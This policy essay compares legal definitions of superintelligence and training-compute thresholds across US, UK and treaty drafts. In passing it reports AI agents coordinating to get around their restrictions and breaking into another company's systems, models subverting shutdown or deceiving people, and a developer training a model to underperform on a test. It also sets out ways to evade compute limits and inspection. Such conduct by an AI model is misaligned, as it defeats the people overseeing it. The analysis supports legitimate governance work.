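| Statement on Superintelligence | Significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | Humans |
| S. 2938 | Works alone for long periods, matches or exceeds humans across most domains, and may modify itself to escape control | Humans, plus a specific danger |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Exceeds humans in most domains or tasks, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Humans or catastrophe |
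| UK draft | Can seriously damage national security by overcoming or getting around the authorities | Catastrophe, on a national scale |
| MIRI treaty draft | Superhuman enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity | Catastrophe |
| Aguirre | High in autonomy, generality and intelligence together | Mostly humans |

A system that answered any question better than any expert but never acted on its own would be superintelligent under the Statement and the Sanders–Casar bill. It would not be under S. 2938 or Aguirre's definition, because both also require autonomy. Exempting such a system is defensible because it is less likely to escape its makers' control, but so is banning it, because a person could still follow its instructions for building a weapon.

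The Sanders–Casar definition is wider than the one in S. 2938 mainly because it joins its two tests with "or". The ban therefore covers a harmless system that beats people in most domains, as well as a system that could bring down humanity but is worse than people at nearly everything else. A loose definition was acceptable in S. 2938 because a mistake would only misdirect a study, but in the Sanders–Casar bill the same looseness would affect who goes to prison.

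### From "match or exceed" to "exceeds"

Sanders and Casar changed their wording between announcing the bill and introducing it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary from September 3, 2026, covered AI that can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and AI that somebody could easily modify to reach that level. The press release of September 23, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, covers AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". The change seems to be in the bill too, because in Stan's account of the text, the system must outperform humans, not just match them.

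We can see which systems the change exempts by supposing that everyone agreed on a list of 100 cognitive domains and a fair way to compare AI with people in each.

| Invented system | Summary of September 3 | Release of September 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Equals people in 90 domains and beats them in 10 | Covered | Not covered |
| Beats people in 40 domains and is worse in 60 | Probably covered, if 40 is a broad range | Not covered |
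| Beats people in 10 domains, but a week of cheap training would raise this to 60 | Covered | Not covered until somebody does the training |
| Beats people in 60 domains and is worse in 40 | Covered | Covered |

The system in the first row is roughly what most people mean by AGI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) notes that superintelligence generally means AI that surpasses AGI, so the later wording fits the bill's name better. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A prosecutor working from the summary could have quoted him as evidence that OpenAI had just released a banned system. His remark is much weaker evidence under the later wording,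 because equaling humans is no longer enough for a system to be banned.

The third row may be the most serious loss, because neither the press release nor Stan's account mentions systems that somebody could easily modify into banned ones. If the final text leaves them out, a developer could stop just short of building a banned system and leave the last week of post-training to a customer. The ban would then apply only after the customer had finished.

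The catastrophe part of the definition also changed. The summary counted "overthrowing or undermining" the US government as disempowering humanity, while the release counts only overthrowing it. This makes the clause much narrower, because "undermining" could have covered a system that writes effective propaganda. Both versions still count the fall of one government as humanity losing power, though that is far less severe than extinction.

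In a second document from September 3, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the ban extends to systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands". But in the summary published with it, a new federal agency would supervise the removal of such abilities. The scope was still unsettled, since a developer whose model resisted being switched off would have had to destroy it under the first description and repair it under the second. Roll Call reports that the introduced bill separately bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include deceiving humans and helping to design weapons. A system that the changed main definition no longer covers may therefore still be illegal under this separate ban.

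### Why "matches humans" needs a named test

All the definitions that compare AI with people assume that somebody can make the comparison. In March 2026, the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation published ARC-AGI-3, a test made for this kind of comparison. Players get small, unfamiliar games without instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games.

On the day of its release, Astra scored 62.7% on this test with the ARC Prize Foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with another one (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). A harness is the software that shows a model the game, passes on its moves and manages what it remembers. The standard harness is the same for every company's models, while the other one uses features that OpenAI designed for managing the model's memory during long tasks.

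If a statute banned AI that "matches humans" at learning new tasks, Astra would seem legal based on its score of 62.7% and illegal based on its score of 99.9%. Both scores are valid. The foundation considers the lower one fair for comparing models because every model gets the same equipment. But a ban on capabilities concerns what a system can do when competently equipped, so the higher score seems the better evidence. The two scores also show that the same model can be banned as part of one system and legal as part of another.

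A usable clause would therefore have to name the test, its version, the harness, the passing mark and the people the system is compared with. The choice of people matters because a chatbot that writes better French than the average American may write worse French than a professional translator. The Statement's "all humans" settles that choice, although it requires a comparison with the best person in the world at every task. The phrases "human cognitive performance" and "human intelligence" don't specify which people to use.

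Even a well-specified test may not measure what a ban needs it to measure. People already reach the maximum score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3, so the test can help show that a system matches humans but not that it exceeds them. It also covers only one kind of ability. The foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. The best model scored only about half a percent when the test was released in March, but a legislature that had written the test into a bill that spring as a distant limit would have had to start again in September.

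The phrase "most domains" is also a problem because the result depends on how the regulator counts domains. Suppose a regulator lists ten domains and a system beats people in four of them, including mathematics, so it is legal. If the regulator splits mathematics into five branches and the system beats people in each, it now wins in eight of fourteen domains and the same system is banned. A legislature could avoid this by attaching a fixed list to the law, but it would then have to decide how much weight to give mathematics against, say, bringing up children. "Most tasks" is worse, since nobody can list every task.

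### Defining the system by the catastrophe

Defining the banned system by the catastrophe it could cause avoids the argument about domains and stays closer to what campaigners fear. But, as the lawyer pointed out in the essay on AGI bans, only the disaster itself could prove that a system meets the definition. Before then, a regulator can only infer this from tests of smaller abilities.

MIRI's treaty draft calls its definition operational, but the definition doesn't specify a measurement or procedure, as operational definitions usually do. To apply it, a regulator would probably have to imagine how an AI could destroy humanity, break the plan into steps and estimate the chance of success at each. Suppose the steps are raising money, copying itself to other computers, obtaining a weapon, using it and defeating the response. If experts treat the five steps as independent, one who gives each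 step a 90% chance of success would give the whole plan 59%, while one who gives each step 50% would give the plan 3%. Both might have seen the same test results. The draft also doesn't specify how likely success must be before an AI "could" destroy humanity.

Law relies on inference in other fields without much trouble. For example, engineers can show that an airliner's wings are too weak without crashing it, by testing parts of the wing and calculating the rest from a well-established theory of how metal fails. AI has no comparable theory for estimating the chance of a takeover from a system's hacking and persuasion scores. The inference is still worth making, but two competent regulators could easily disagree about the result.

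MIRI's treaty draft reduces the problem by relying very little on its definition of superintelligence. Anyone who trains AI beyond fixed limits on computation without authorization is assumed to be aiming at superintelligence, so an inspector who found such a run would not have to decide whether the finished system could destroy humanity.

The UK draft shortens the inference by lowering the bar. Testers can build a copy of a police or government network and see whether an AI system can disable it, which is much easier than simulating the end of humanity. But this also makes the definition very broad. It covers any AI system that can do the necessary damage and can adapt its behavior in ways its developers did not fully specify. A fairly simple program that hardly anyone would call intelligent might qualify as an artificial superintelligence if it spread through computer networks and silenced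 police radios across the country.

The word "circumvent" makes the definition broader still, because it can mean evading an authority, as a burglar does when he gets away from the police. If evasion is enough, any AI system that can carry out a damaging cyberattack would meet this part of the definition, since the UK's intelligence services are responsible for protecting important networks, among other things. A court could read the word more strictly and require the system to put an authority out of action. The list of authorities is oddly narrow. It omits Parliament, the courts, the Scottish government and the companies that run the power grid. A system that could shut down the grid would therefore meet this part of the definition only through its effect on the police or the army, or its ability to get around them.

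None of these texts deals clearly with groups of AI systems. In July 2026 more than 1,000 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) exchanged messages and coordinated to get around their restrictions, as Sanders' office recounts in its September 3 release. A group like this may exceed a threshold that each agent is well below. Tegmark would count a cluster of AIs as a superintelligence, and MIRI's definition of AI as a "computational system" could probably include one. A drafter could make clear that groups are covered by adding the words "alone or together with other systems".

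### Two models under six definitions

The table applies each definition to GPT-6 Astra and to the example model, which completes its simulated network attack in one of ten runs. It uses the Sanders–Casar bill as introduced.

| Definition | GPT-6 Astra | The example model |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Outside | Outside |
| S. 2938 (no ban, only testing) | Disputed | Outside |
| Sanders–Casar, comparison with humans | Disputed | Outside, if the comparison is with skilled people |
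| Sanders–Casar, catastrophe | Probably outside | Outside |
| UK draft | Arguably inside | Disputed |
| MIRI treaty draft | Probably outside | Outside |
| Aguirre | Depends on where "high" begins | Outside |

The Statement's wording is the easiest to apply to Astra, which does not significantly outperform all humans. It matches people on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and falls well behind them with another. Under the Sanders–Casar comparison, OpenAI's lawyers could cite the score of 62.7%, and a government could cite the fields in which Astra is better than most specialists. Neither side could show that it was right without an agreed list of domains. OpenAI would have had a weaker case under the earlier summary, because Astra plausibly matches people across a broad range of tasks.

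The earlier summary might also have covered the example model. A language model of its size can translate, summarize and answer factual questions at least as well as the average person, and a prosecutor might call that a broad range of tasks. Hundreds of ordinary chatbots would then count as superintelligent. The word "exceeds" doesn't fully remove this risk, since such a chatbot also outperforms the average person at many tasks, but "most domains" makes the prosecutor's argument much harder.

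The UK draft is the only text under which the example model's hacking matters. The draft's definition requires only that a system "can" cause serious damage, and the model could break into a police network about once in ten attempts if the network resembled the simulated one. The model's developer would reply that a simulation without defenders proves little about a real network, and that breaking in doesn't put the police out of action. OpenAI would have a weaker defense for Astra, which it released in September, because its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July, and Astra is probably no worse at hacking than they were. ControlAI may be happy for the ban to cover a product already on sale, but someone who voted for a ban on superintelligence might be surprised that it did.

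### Whether the law should wait for a test

These disputed verdicts support the common objection to banning superintelligence that nobody has an agreed technical test for it. No such test has appeared even though the idea dates back to at least the 1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" that could surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. The Statement's wording is not much more precise than his. People who raise this objection argue that if specialists can't say whether Astra fits, a company can't know in advance what it may build.

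Supporters of broad wording can answer that a precise test would be easy to evade. If a law banned any model that scored 90% on ARC-AGI-3, a developer could stop at 89%, train the model to do badly on that one test, or avoid building the harness that shows its full ability. A broad term would still cover the model in all three cases. ControlAI's draft seems to follow this reasoning in its rules on precursor skills, such as hacking. Under those rules, the government may prescribe tests and thresholds for deciding whether a model has improved at these skills, but the results are evidence rather than conclusive proof.

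The reply is a good reason not to rely on a single test, but it doesn't justify having none, because a developer who wants to obey a broad term still has to find out what it covers. Most of these texts also include something more definite than the broad term. The Sanders–Casar bill would pause work on systems above a stated amount of training computation, and MIRI's treaty draft has its own limits. If those limits held, developers would seldom get close enough to superintelligence for anyone to need the definition. The definition would matter most if the limits failed, for example because somebody had learned to train a much more capable model with less computation, and a regulator would then have to apply the vaguest part of the law to the most dangerous case.

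### A word with two official meanings

In September 2026, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that "artificial" makes intelligence "sound fake" and that US documents would say "super" instead. Croxton's *'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes this as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art. On September 29, Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It tells federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, reports, websites and other non-statutory documents, according to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*.

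Under the order's provision, quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, "Super Intelligence" covers whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. That definition includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set, so the US government's official use of the term covers even a spam filter.

The two meanings have already caused people to talk past each other. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Trump told the General Assembly, "We will only encourage superintelligence." He seems to have meant AI in general, but Casar replied that superintelligence could kill countless people and that Trump wanted to encourage it. The Justice Department has since adopted the new usage. An October memorandum tells a task force to develop guidance on prosecuting "unlawful SI-related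 conduct", which means crimes involving ordinary AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

The order has little legal effect for now. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that it changes no statute and puts no duties on private companies. The order's definition also does not apply where a law provides otherwise, so if Congress passed the Sanders–Casar bill, a court would use the bill's definition. Officials would still have to distinguish two similar terms, since they would write "Super Intelligence" for all AI and "artificial superintelligence" for the banned kind.

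A statute that banned "superintelligence" without defining it would be more open to challenge, because judges would look at how people use the word to find its ordinary meaning. A defendant could argue that the government's own documents use the word for every AI system, that Congress can't have meant to ban spam filters, and that the law is therefore too unclear to enforce. The argument might well fail, because a judge could tell from the rest of the statute what Congress meant, but it wasn't available to defendants before September.

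Congress could make the confusion permanent by adopting a legal definition of "Super Intelligence". The order required the president's science adviser to propose one by late November 2026, along with changes to existing laws that mention artificial intelligence. Arnold & Porter note that only Congress can adopt such a definition, and that a broader or narrower one could change which products those laws cover. If Congress adopted the proposal, "super intelligence" in most federal laws would mean something different from "artificial superintelligence" in a ban. Schuett's advice to leave the word "AI" out of scope definitions applies here too. A drafter could give the banned system a neutral label, such as "prohibited system", and put the whole meaning into the definition, so that a change in official vocabulary couldn't affect it.

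## Drawing the line by training compute

Several of the texts that define superintelligence loosely also set a compute threshold. They ban or pause training runs that use more than a stated amount of computation, or require official approval for them, whatever the finished model can do. A threshold lets regulators act on the size of a training run, which they can mostly measure, without having to judge whether the system is dangerous, which they can't yet do.

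A developer can tell how large a training run will be before it starts, because it has to choose the model's size, collect the data and reserve the chips in advance. Outsiders can partly check this, because the thousands of chips that a very large run needs are hard to hide. Training compute is also loosely related to danger, since models have generally become more capable as developers used more computation to train them. But Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities, and they chose low limits for that reason.

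### Estimating the size of a training run

Training an ordinary language model takes about six operations for each parameter and each token. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, occur as the token passes forward through the model. The other four or so occur when the training program works backward to calculate how to adjust the parameter. This gives a simple formula:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

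The example model has 70 billion parameters and was pre-trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Reinforcement learning added 5 × 10^23 FLOP, for a total of 6.8 × 10^24.

A second method calculates training compute from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the time they ran and the share of their capacity that the training used. Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip commonly used as a yardstick, can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and training might use 40% of that. At that rate, about 2,000 H100s could pre-train the example model in three months.

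The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the AI Act allow developers to use either method if they judge the estimate accurate to within 30%. For the example model, that means a total between about 4.8 × 10^24 and 8.8 × 10^24. This margin matters only near a limit, where a developer that reported 9 × 10^24, for example, might have exceeded 10^25.

### The limits in current texts

MIRI has published two versions of its treaty draft, one in the paper by Scher and colleagues and one on If Anyone Builds It. Both set the same limits on training. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains an earlier draft. The figure for the Sanders–Casar bill comes from The Standard's account of the House version.

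| Text | Limit in FLOP | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI treaty draft | 10^22 for a training run | The developer needs approval, and inspectors may monitor the run |
| MIRI treaty draft | 10^23 for a post-training run | Banned |
| MIRI treaty draft | 10^24 for any training run | Banned |
| Miotti's treaty draft | 10^21 | Regulation |
| Miotti's treaty draft | 10^24 | Development, possession and use banned |
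| Sanders–Casar bill | 10^25 | No training, modifying or fine-tuning during the pause |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The law presumes "high-impact capabilities", which bring extra safety duties |
| S. 2938 | 10^26 | No release unless the developer joins the federal testing program |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | The developer must publish safety information and report serious incidents |

The texts that would ban training set lower compute limits than those that only add duties. Supporters of a ban want developers to stop well before anything dangerous exists, while SB 53 was meant to reach a few very large companies and leave everyone else alone. S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill before the U.S. Senate, doesn't limit training. A company could train a model of any size and would break the law only by staying out of the testing program or by releasing the model without joining, with a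 penalty of at least $1 million a day.

Sanders and Casar's official summary of their bill mentions the pause but gives no compute threshold. News reports differ slightly on the threshold in the bill. The Standard gives "at least" 10^25 operations, while Landes gives "more than" 10^25. The difference could affect only a run that used exactly 10^25 operations, and no estimate is accurate enough to identify such a run.

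MIRI's draft is the only one with a detailed procedure for the runs it leaves legal. Before a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer's government must send the treaty's inspectors all the training code and an estimate of the total computation, and give them supervised access to the data. In the version on If Anyone Builds It, a run is approved if the inspectors don't respond within 30 days, but they can respond that they need more time. They can also request copies of the model during training and order a pause if they see worrying abilities. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval.

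The table below shows the result for the example model, assuming its developer carried out both stages after the rule took effect.

| Text | Pre-training, 6.3 × 10^24 | Reinforcement learning, 5 × 10^23 |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI treaty draft | Banned | Banned |
| Miotti's treaty draft | Banned | Banned, since the model is already over the limit |
| Sanders–Casar pause | Allowed | Allowed |
| EU AI Act | No presumption | No presumption |
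| S. 2938 and SB 53 | Outside | Outside |

These verdicts are much firmer than the ones in the previous section because nobody has to decide what "most domains" means. But they depend entirely on where each drafter set the limit. The example model is more than six times over MIRI's main limit and at about a fifteenth of the limit in S. 2938, and neither figure reflects that it can sometimes attack a network. MIRI's limit would also have stopped some well-known models. Scher and colleagues cite estimates of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

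Under MIRI's treaty, people could keep using the example model if it existed before the treaty took effect, but any further training would count as post-training and could not exceed 10^23 FLOP. Miotti's draft bans possession and use as well as development, so the owner would have to give up the model.

The Sanders–Casar pause seems stricter than MIRI's draft about modifying models over 10^25 FLOP. Suppose a hospital wants to adapt such a model, already on sale, to its own records, using only 10^18 FLOP. MIRI's draft would let the hospital do this without telling anyone. Under the pause, as The Standard describes it, nobody may modify or fine-tune a covered system, however small the change.

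### What counts toward the total

A compute limit can't be more precise than its rules for counting, and developers can spend computation on a model in ways the simple formula leaves out.

Developers can, for example, use compute to prepare the data. Many now train partly on synthetic data, which is text written by another model. Writing text takes about two operations per parameter per token, because there is no backward step. If a model with 400 billion parameters wrote a third of the example model's training text, or 5 trillion tokens, it would use 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding the 6.8 × 10^24 used to train the example model would bring the total to 1.08 × 10^25, just over the European line.

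The recitals of the EU AI Act, which explain its provisions, count all computation used for activities meant to improve the model before release, including pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. MIRI's draft is narrower because it defines a training run as a process that "optimizes an AI's parameters", and generating synthetic data doesn't change any parameters.

Reinforcement learning raises a similar problem, because the model's attempts at its tasks can take much more computation than the adjustments to its parameters. If the attempts account for four fifths of the 5 × 10^23 FLOP in the example model's second stage, the adjustments take 10^23 FLOP, exactly MIRI's limit for post-training, and the stage would be legal if only they counted. The draft names reinforcement learning as a form of training, so an inspector would have good grounds for counting the attempts too.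 A drafter could make this explicit by adding "including all computation used to generate attempts, scores or data for the run".

Training compute is hardest to count for distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one. Suppose the example model generates 2 trillion tokens and a developer uses them to train a new model with 7 billion parameters.

| What the regulator counts | Total in FLOP | Under MIRI's draft |
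|---|---|---|
| Training the small model | 8.4 × 10^22 | Needs approval |
| The same, plus writing the text | 3.6 × 10^23 | Needs approval |
| The same, plus training the example model | 7.2 × 10^24 | Banned |

If only the small model's training counts, developers could give it abilities that took far more computation to create. If all the computation behind its teacher counts too, almost any small model taught by a large one would be illegal, and its developer might not know how much computation the teacher took. The first approach fits the wording of MIRI's draft better, but the second seems to fit its purpose better. Under the recitals of the AI Act, the computation used to generate the teacher's text would count, but the recitals don't mention the teacher's own training.

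A limit on training compute can also miss merged models. A developer can average the parameters of two models to make a third, which takes hardly any computation. If each of the originals took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the merged model draws on 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP of training, but no single training run passed 10^25. A sensible rule would add up the training compute of all the models whose parameters went into the new one.

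Splitting a run is a simpler way to get under a limit. MIRI's draft bans "any post-training run" above 10^23, and under that wording the developer of the example model could divide its reinforcement learning into six runs of about 8 × 10^22. Inspectors would still have to approve each run and could refuse. With 51 runs of just under 10^22, the developer wouldn't need approval. A tribunal might treat the series as one run, but it would be safer to follow SB 53, which adds the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original training.

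S. 2938 has the opposite problem. It covers a system "trained using" more than 10^26 operations of computing power, but defines computing power to include resources that "deploy, and run" models. On a literal reading, a model trained with less could pass the threshold if enough people used it. A court would probably reject that reading because of the word "trained". The same vague definition appeared in Miotti's 2023 draft.

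Drafters also have to define an operation. Chips can calculate with numbers of 32, 16 or 8 binary digits (bits), and shorter numbers are faster to process but less exact. Miotti counts 32-bit operations without explaining how to convert the shorter ones that developers use. If a regulator counted an 8-bit operation as a quarter of a 32-bit one, an 8-bit run of 3 × 10^24 operations would count as 7.5 × 10^23 and become legal. Scher and colleagues avoid this by counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher.

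If a second company does the later training, the counting rules also determine who is responsible. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. The example model's reinforcement learning used about 8% as much, so a separate company could have added the hacking ability without becoming the provider of a new model. This threshold may be reasonable for paperwork about training data, but it would be a poor rule for a ban.

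### What inspectors can see

To support its limits on training, MIRI's draft also bans keeping a cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. Sixteen chips at 10^15 operations per second each, with 40% of their capacity in use, perform 6.4 × 10^15 useful operations per second. The table shows how long different training runs would take on a cluster of that size.

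| Training run | FLOP | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's limit for monitoring | 10^22 | 18 days |
| MIRI's limit for post-training | 10^23 | 6 months |
| The example model's reinforcement learning | 5 × 10^23 | 2.5 years |
| MIRI's limit for all training | 10^24 | 5 years |
| The example model's pre-training | 6.3 × 10^24 | More than 30 years |

The cluster rule makes a forbidden pre-training run impractically slow on unmonitored chips. It is much weaker against forbidden post-training, since someone with a copy of a strong model could reach the limit in half a year. H100s work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which would halve all these times.

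A cheat could also connect many small clusters. A hundred of them, working together with no loss of efficiency, would reach 10^24 FLOP in 18 days. MIRI's draft treats chips networked to work together as one cluster, so this would be illegal, but inspectors would have to discover the connection. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their maximum size or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, but concedes that competent adversaries might evade the internet providers' checks.

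Other legislators have proposed covering only much larger sites. A bill in the previous U.S. Congress defined a covered data center by a capacity of 10^20 operations, presumably per second, which would take about 100,000 H100s. At 40% use, a site just under that line could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about three days. This definition may suit a law meant to monitor the very largest projects, but it couldn't support a ban that starts at 10^25 FLOP.

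Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to know what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, reviewed the available methods, assuming that a government is trying hard to cheat. They thought recognizing training from power consumption alone would probably be difficult, but easier if inspectors had temporary access to the code and could learn what each kind of work looks like.

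They were more hopeful about slowing the connections between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. When a model answers questions, only text has to pass through the slow link. In a training run spread over many groups, the groups must constantly exchange parameter updates, which are far larger. The slow link therefore allows ordinary use but makes large-scale training inefficient. Inspectors don't have to read anyone's code, but they do need physical access to check that nobody has added a cable.

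A third approach is for the data center to keep a register of all the work its chips do, and for inspectors to run some of it again to see whether the results match. The owner then tries to show that too little chip time is left over for a forbidden run. This takes very complete records. A data center with 10,000 H100s at 40% use performs about 10^25 operations in 30 days. If inspectors can account for 90% of them, the remaining 10% is still enough for a run of 10^24 operations, MIRI's limit for all training. The inspectors also need a computer that both sides trust for the repeat runs, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

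Scher and Thiergart concluded that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of development, although inspectors with enough access could often do without them. Barnett describes a last resort in which states switch off their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm that they are off. That would be convincing but would also end the ordinary use of AI that MIRI tries to preserve in its draft.

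Even perfect monitoring would reveal only whether a developer was training a model or using one, how much training took place, and perhaps what method the developer used, so it couldn't show whether the example model learned to defend networks or to attack them.

### How a fixed limit ages

Researchers keep reducing the computation needed for a given level of ability by improving model design, training methods and data. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that this computation falls threefold each year. Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold.

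If the computation needed falls by a factor of r each year, a hundredfold fall takes log 100 / log r years.

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Time for a hundredfold fall | What a run of 10^25 FLOP could achieve after two years, in today's FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 9 × 10^25 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 3.6 × 10^26 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 3.6 × 10^28 |

Under MIRI's draft, an ability that needs 10^24 FLOP today is at the edge of the ban. If the compute it needs fell a hundredfold, to 10^22 FLOP, it would be at the lower end of the draft's range, and somebody could produce it without approval in 18 days on 16 chips. At the slowest of the three rates, that would happen a little over four years after the treaty took effect.

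The size of the clusters that inspectors need to watch would fall at the same rate. If it fell threefold a year, a threshold of 16 H100s would have to drop to a single H100 after about two and a half years, and after that inspectors would have to look at consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is feasible and think it would be wrong in any case.

The estimates differ widely, which is a serious problem for a drafter because a limit that lasts four years at one rate lasts about thirteen months at another. They probably differ partly because they measure different things, such as how well a model predicts text or how well it solves hard problems. Progress is also uneven. Ho and colleagues, cited by Scher's group, estimated in 2024 that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold on its own. If a treaty body cut its limits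 to a third every January and another such invention appeared in February, the limits would fall roughly two years behind.

The rate could be slower for two reasons. Some savings may appear only in very large runs. If so, the small runs that a ban leaves legal would improve less. A ban on large runs would also stop researchers from running the experiments they use to learn what works at scale. Neither effect is certain enough to justify leaving a limit unchanged for ten years.

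New frontier models don't always use more training compute than earlier ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI training, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, released about five months earlier. OpenAI seems to have put more of its effort into post-training a smaller model. A compute limit set between the two would have applied to GPT-4.5 but not to GPT-5, even though GPT-5 was more capable at most tasks.

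A fixed threshold can become too broad as well as too narrow. When European legislators chose 10^25 FLOP, only a handful of models had been trained with that much compute, but by mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted more than thirty. A ban at that level would now cover many products people use every day.

Most drafters expect to revise their figures. Miotti's draft requires a review at least once a year, and the Sanders–Casar bill would adjust its figure annually. S. 2938 would let the energy secretary propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it. Who revises a limit affects how quickly it can follow the technology. In 2023 Miotti proposed a ban above 10^24 operations, and Scher and colleagues proposed the same figure two years later. If efficiency improved threefold a year, the newer limit would permit models as capable as those that needed about nine times as much compute in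 2023.

MIRI's draft restricts research into better AI methods as well as training. Scher and colleagues say such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but argue that AI ability grows with both computation and better methods, so limiting computation alone would only delay more capable AI.

### Computation at the time of use

A limit on training compute doesn't cover the compute people use to run the finished model. Reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer, often do better when they have more time. Users can also let a model try again.

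The example model completes its simulated attack in one of ten runs. If the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once is 65% after 10 attempts and 90% after 22. If each attempt takes 10 million tokens, at two operations per parameter per token, 22 attempts take about 3 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of what the reinforcement learning took. Repeated attempts therefore make an unreliable attacker fairly reliable without adding to the model's training compute. On a real network, defenders might notice the early failures, so the gain would probably be smaller.

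Adding the compute used to run a model to the total that the law counts wouldn't help much, because a translation service with millions of customers uses far more of it than one person using a model to attack a power company. A limit on compute per task would make more sense, but somebody would have to monitor each task.

Controlling use is also much harder than controlling training. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once a dangerous model exists, a government would have to watch every small cluster that could run it. It could hardly verify that a rival had deleted all its copies, since the largest open models fit into about a terabyte of storage. Inspectors might still catch a model that is dangerous only when run with very large amounts of computation, because the user would need a large cluster that inspectors already monitor,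 but the example model doesn't need that much computation to be dangerous.

### A limit as a first filter

Many people who favor compute thresholds accept most of these criticisms. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that training compute should serve as an initial filter to identify models that deserve closer attention, and that decisions about those models should rest on better evidence. The filter can be crude because a developer whose harmless model is stopped loses some time while somebody examines it, and most developers never have to deal with the regulator.

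Under the EU AI Act, roughly speaking, a model's training compute determines who has to argue first about its risks. A developer whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP can try to show that it doesn't pose the risks the law is concerned with, and the Commission can designate a smaller model on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users.

A ban based on training compute alone has no second stage, so a weather model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP would break MIRI's limit even though nobody thinks it threatens humanity. The draft therefore lets the treaty's council authorize exceptions for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. These may exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision.

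Exceptions don't help with dangerous small models. One remedy is to set a lower limit for a risky field. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but lowered the threshold to 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. This solves part of the problem but requires defining the field.

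Defenders of a low limit can reply that a treaty on superintelligence needs to stop developers well before a point that nobody can locate, and that it can do this without catching every model that can break into a computer. A crude number that inspectors can check may work better for this purpose than a precise test that doesn't exist yet. This is a good argument for MIRI's 10^24, provided that somebody keeps lowering the limit. The argument is weaker for 10^25 or 10^26, because developers have already released models of that size and a ban there would stop only the next ones. The example model would also be below both of these limits, so unless the law had another trigger, no regulator would ask to see the test in which it completed the attack.

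## Turning a named capability into a test

A model that stays under every compute limit can still have dangerous abilities, so some drafters name those abilities directly. ControlAI's draft UK bill does this in section 5, alongside its broad definition of superintelligence. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill in September 2026, and the definition of superintelligence quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) is almost identical to the draft's. The bill probably won't become law, since private members' bills very rarely do (Out-Law, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). But few texts go further in listing the abilities that worry people who want a ban.

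### Four skills without a pass mark

The bill calls these abilities precursor skills. Getting better at one is supposed to indicate that a system is closer to superintelligence. A minister would have to specify four skills in regulations and could add others.

| Precursor skill | What the system can do | What a tester would still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Gain unauthorized access to computer systems or networks | How well protected the systems are |
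| Human manipulation | Persuade or deceive people into acts that foreseeably cause serious harm | Which harmless act can stand in for the harmful one |
| Acquiring money | Obtain or control enough money, credit or income to buy services, staff or other resources | How much money is enough |
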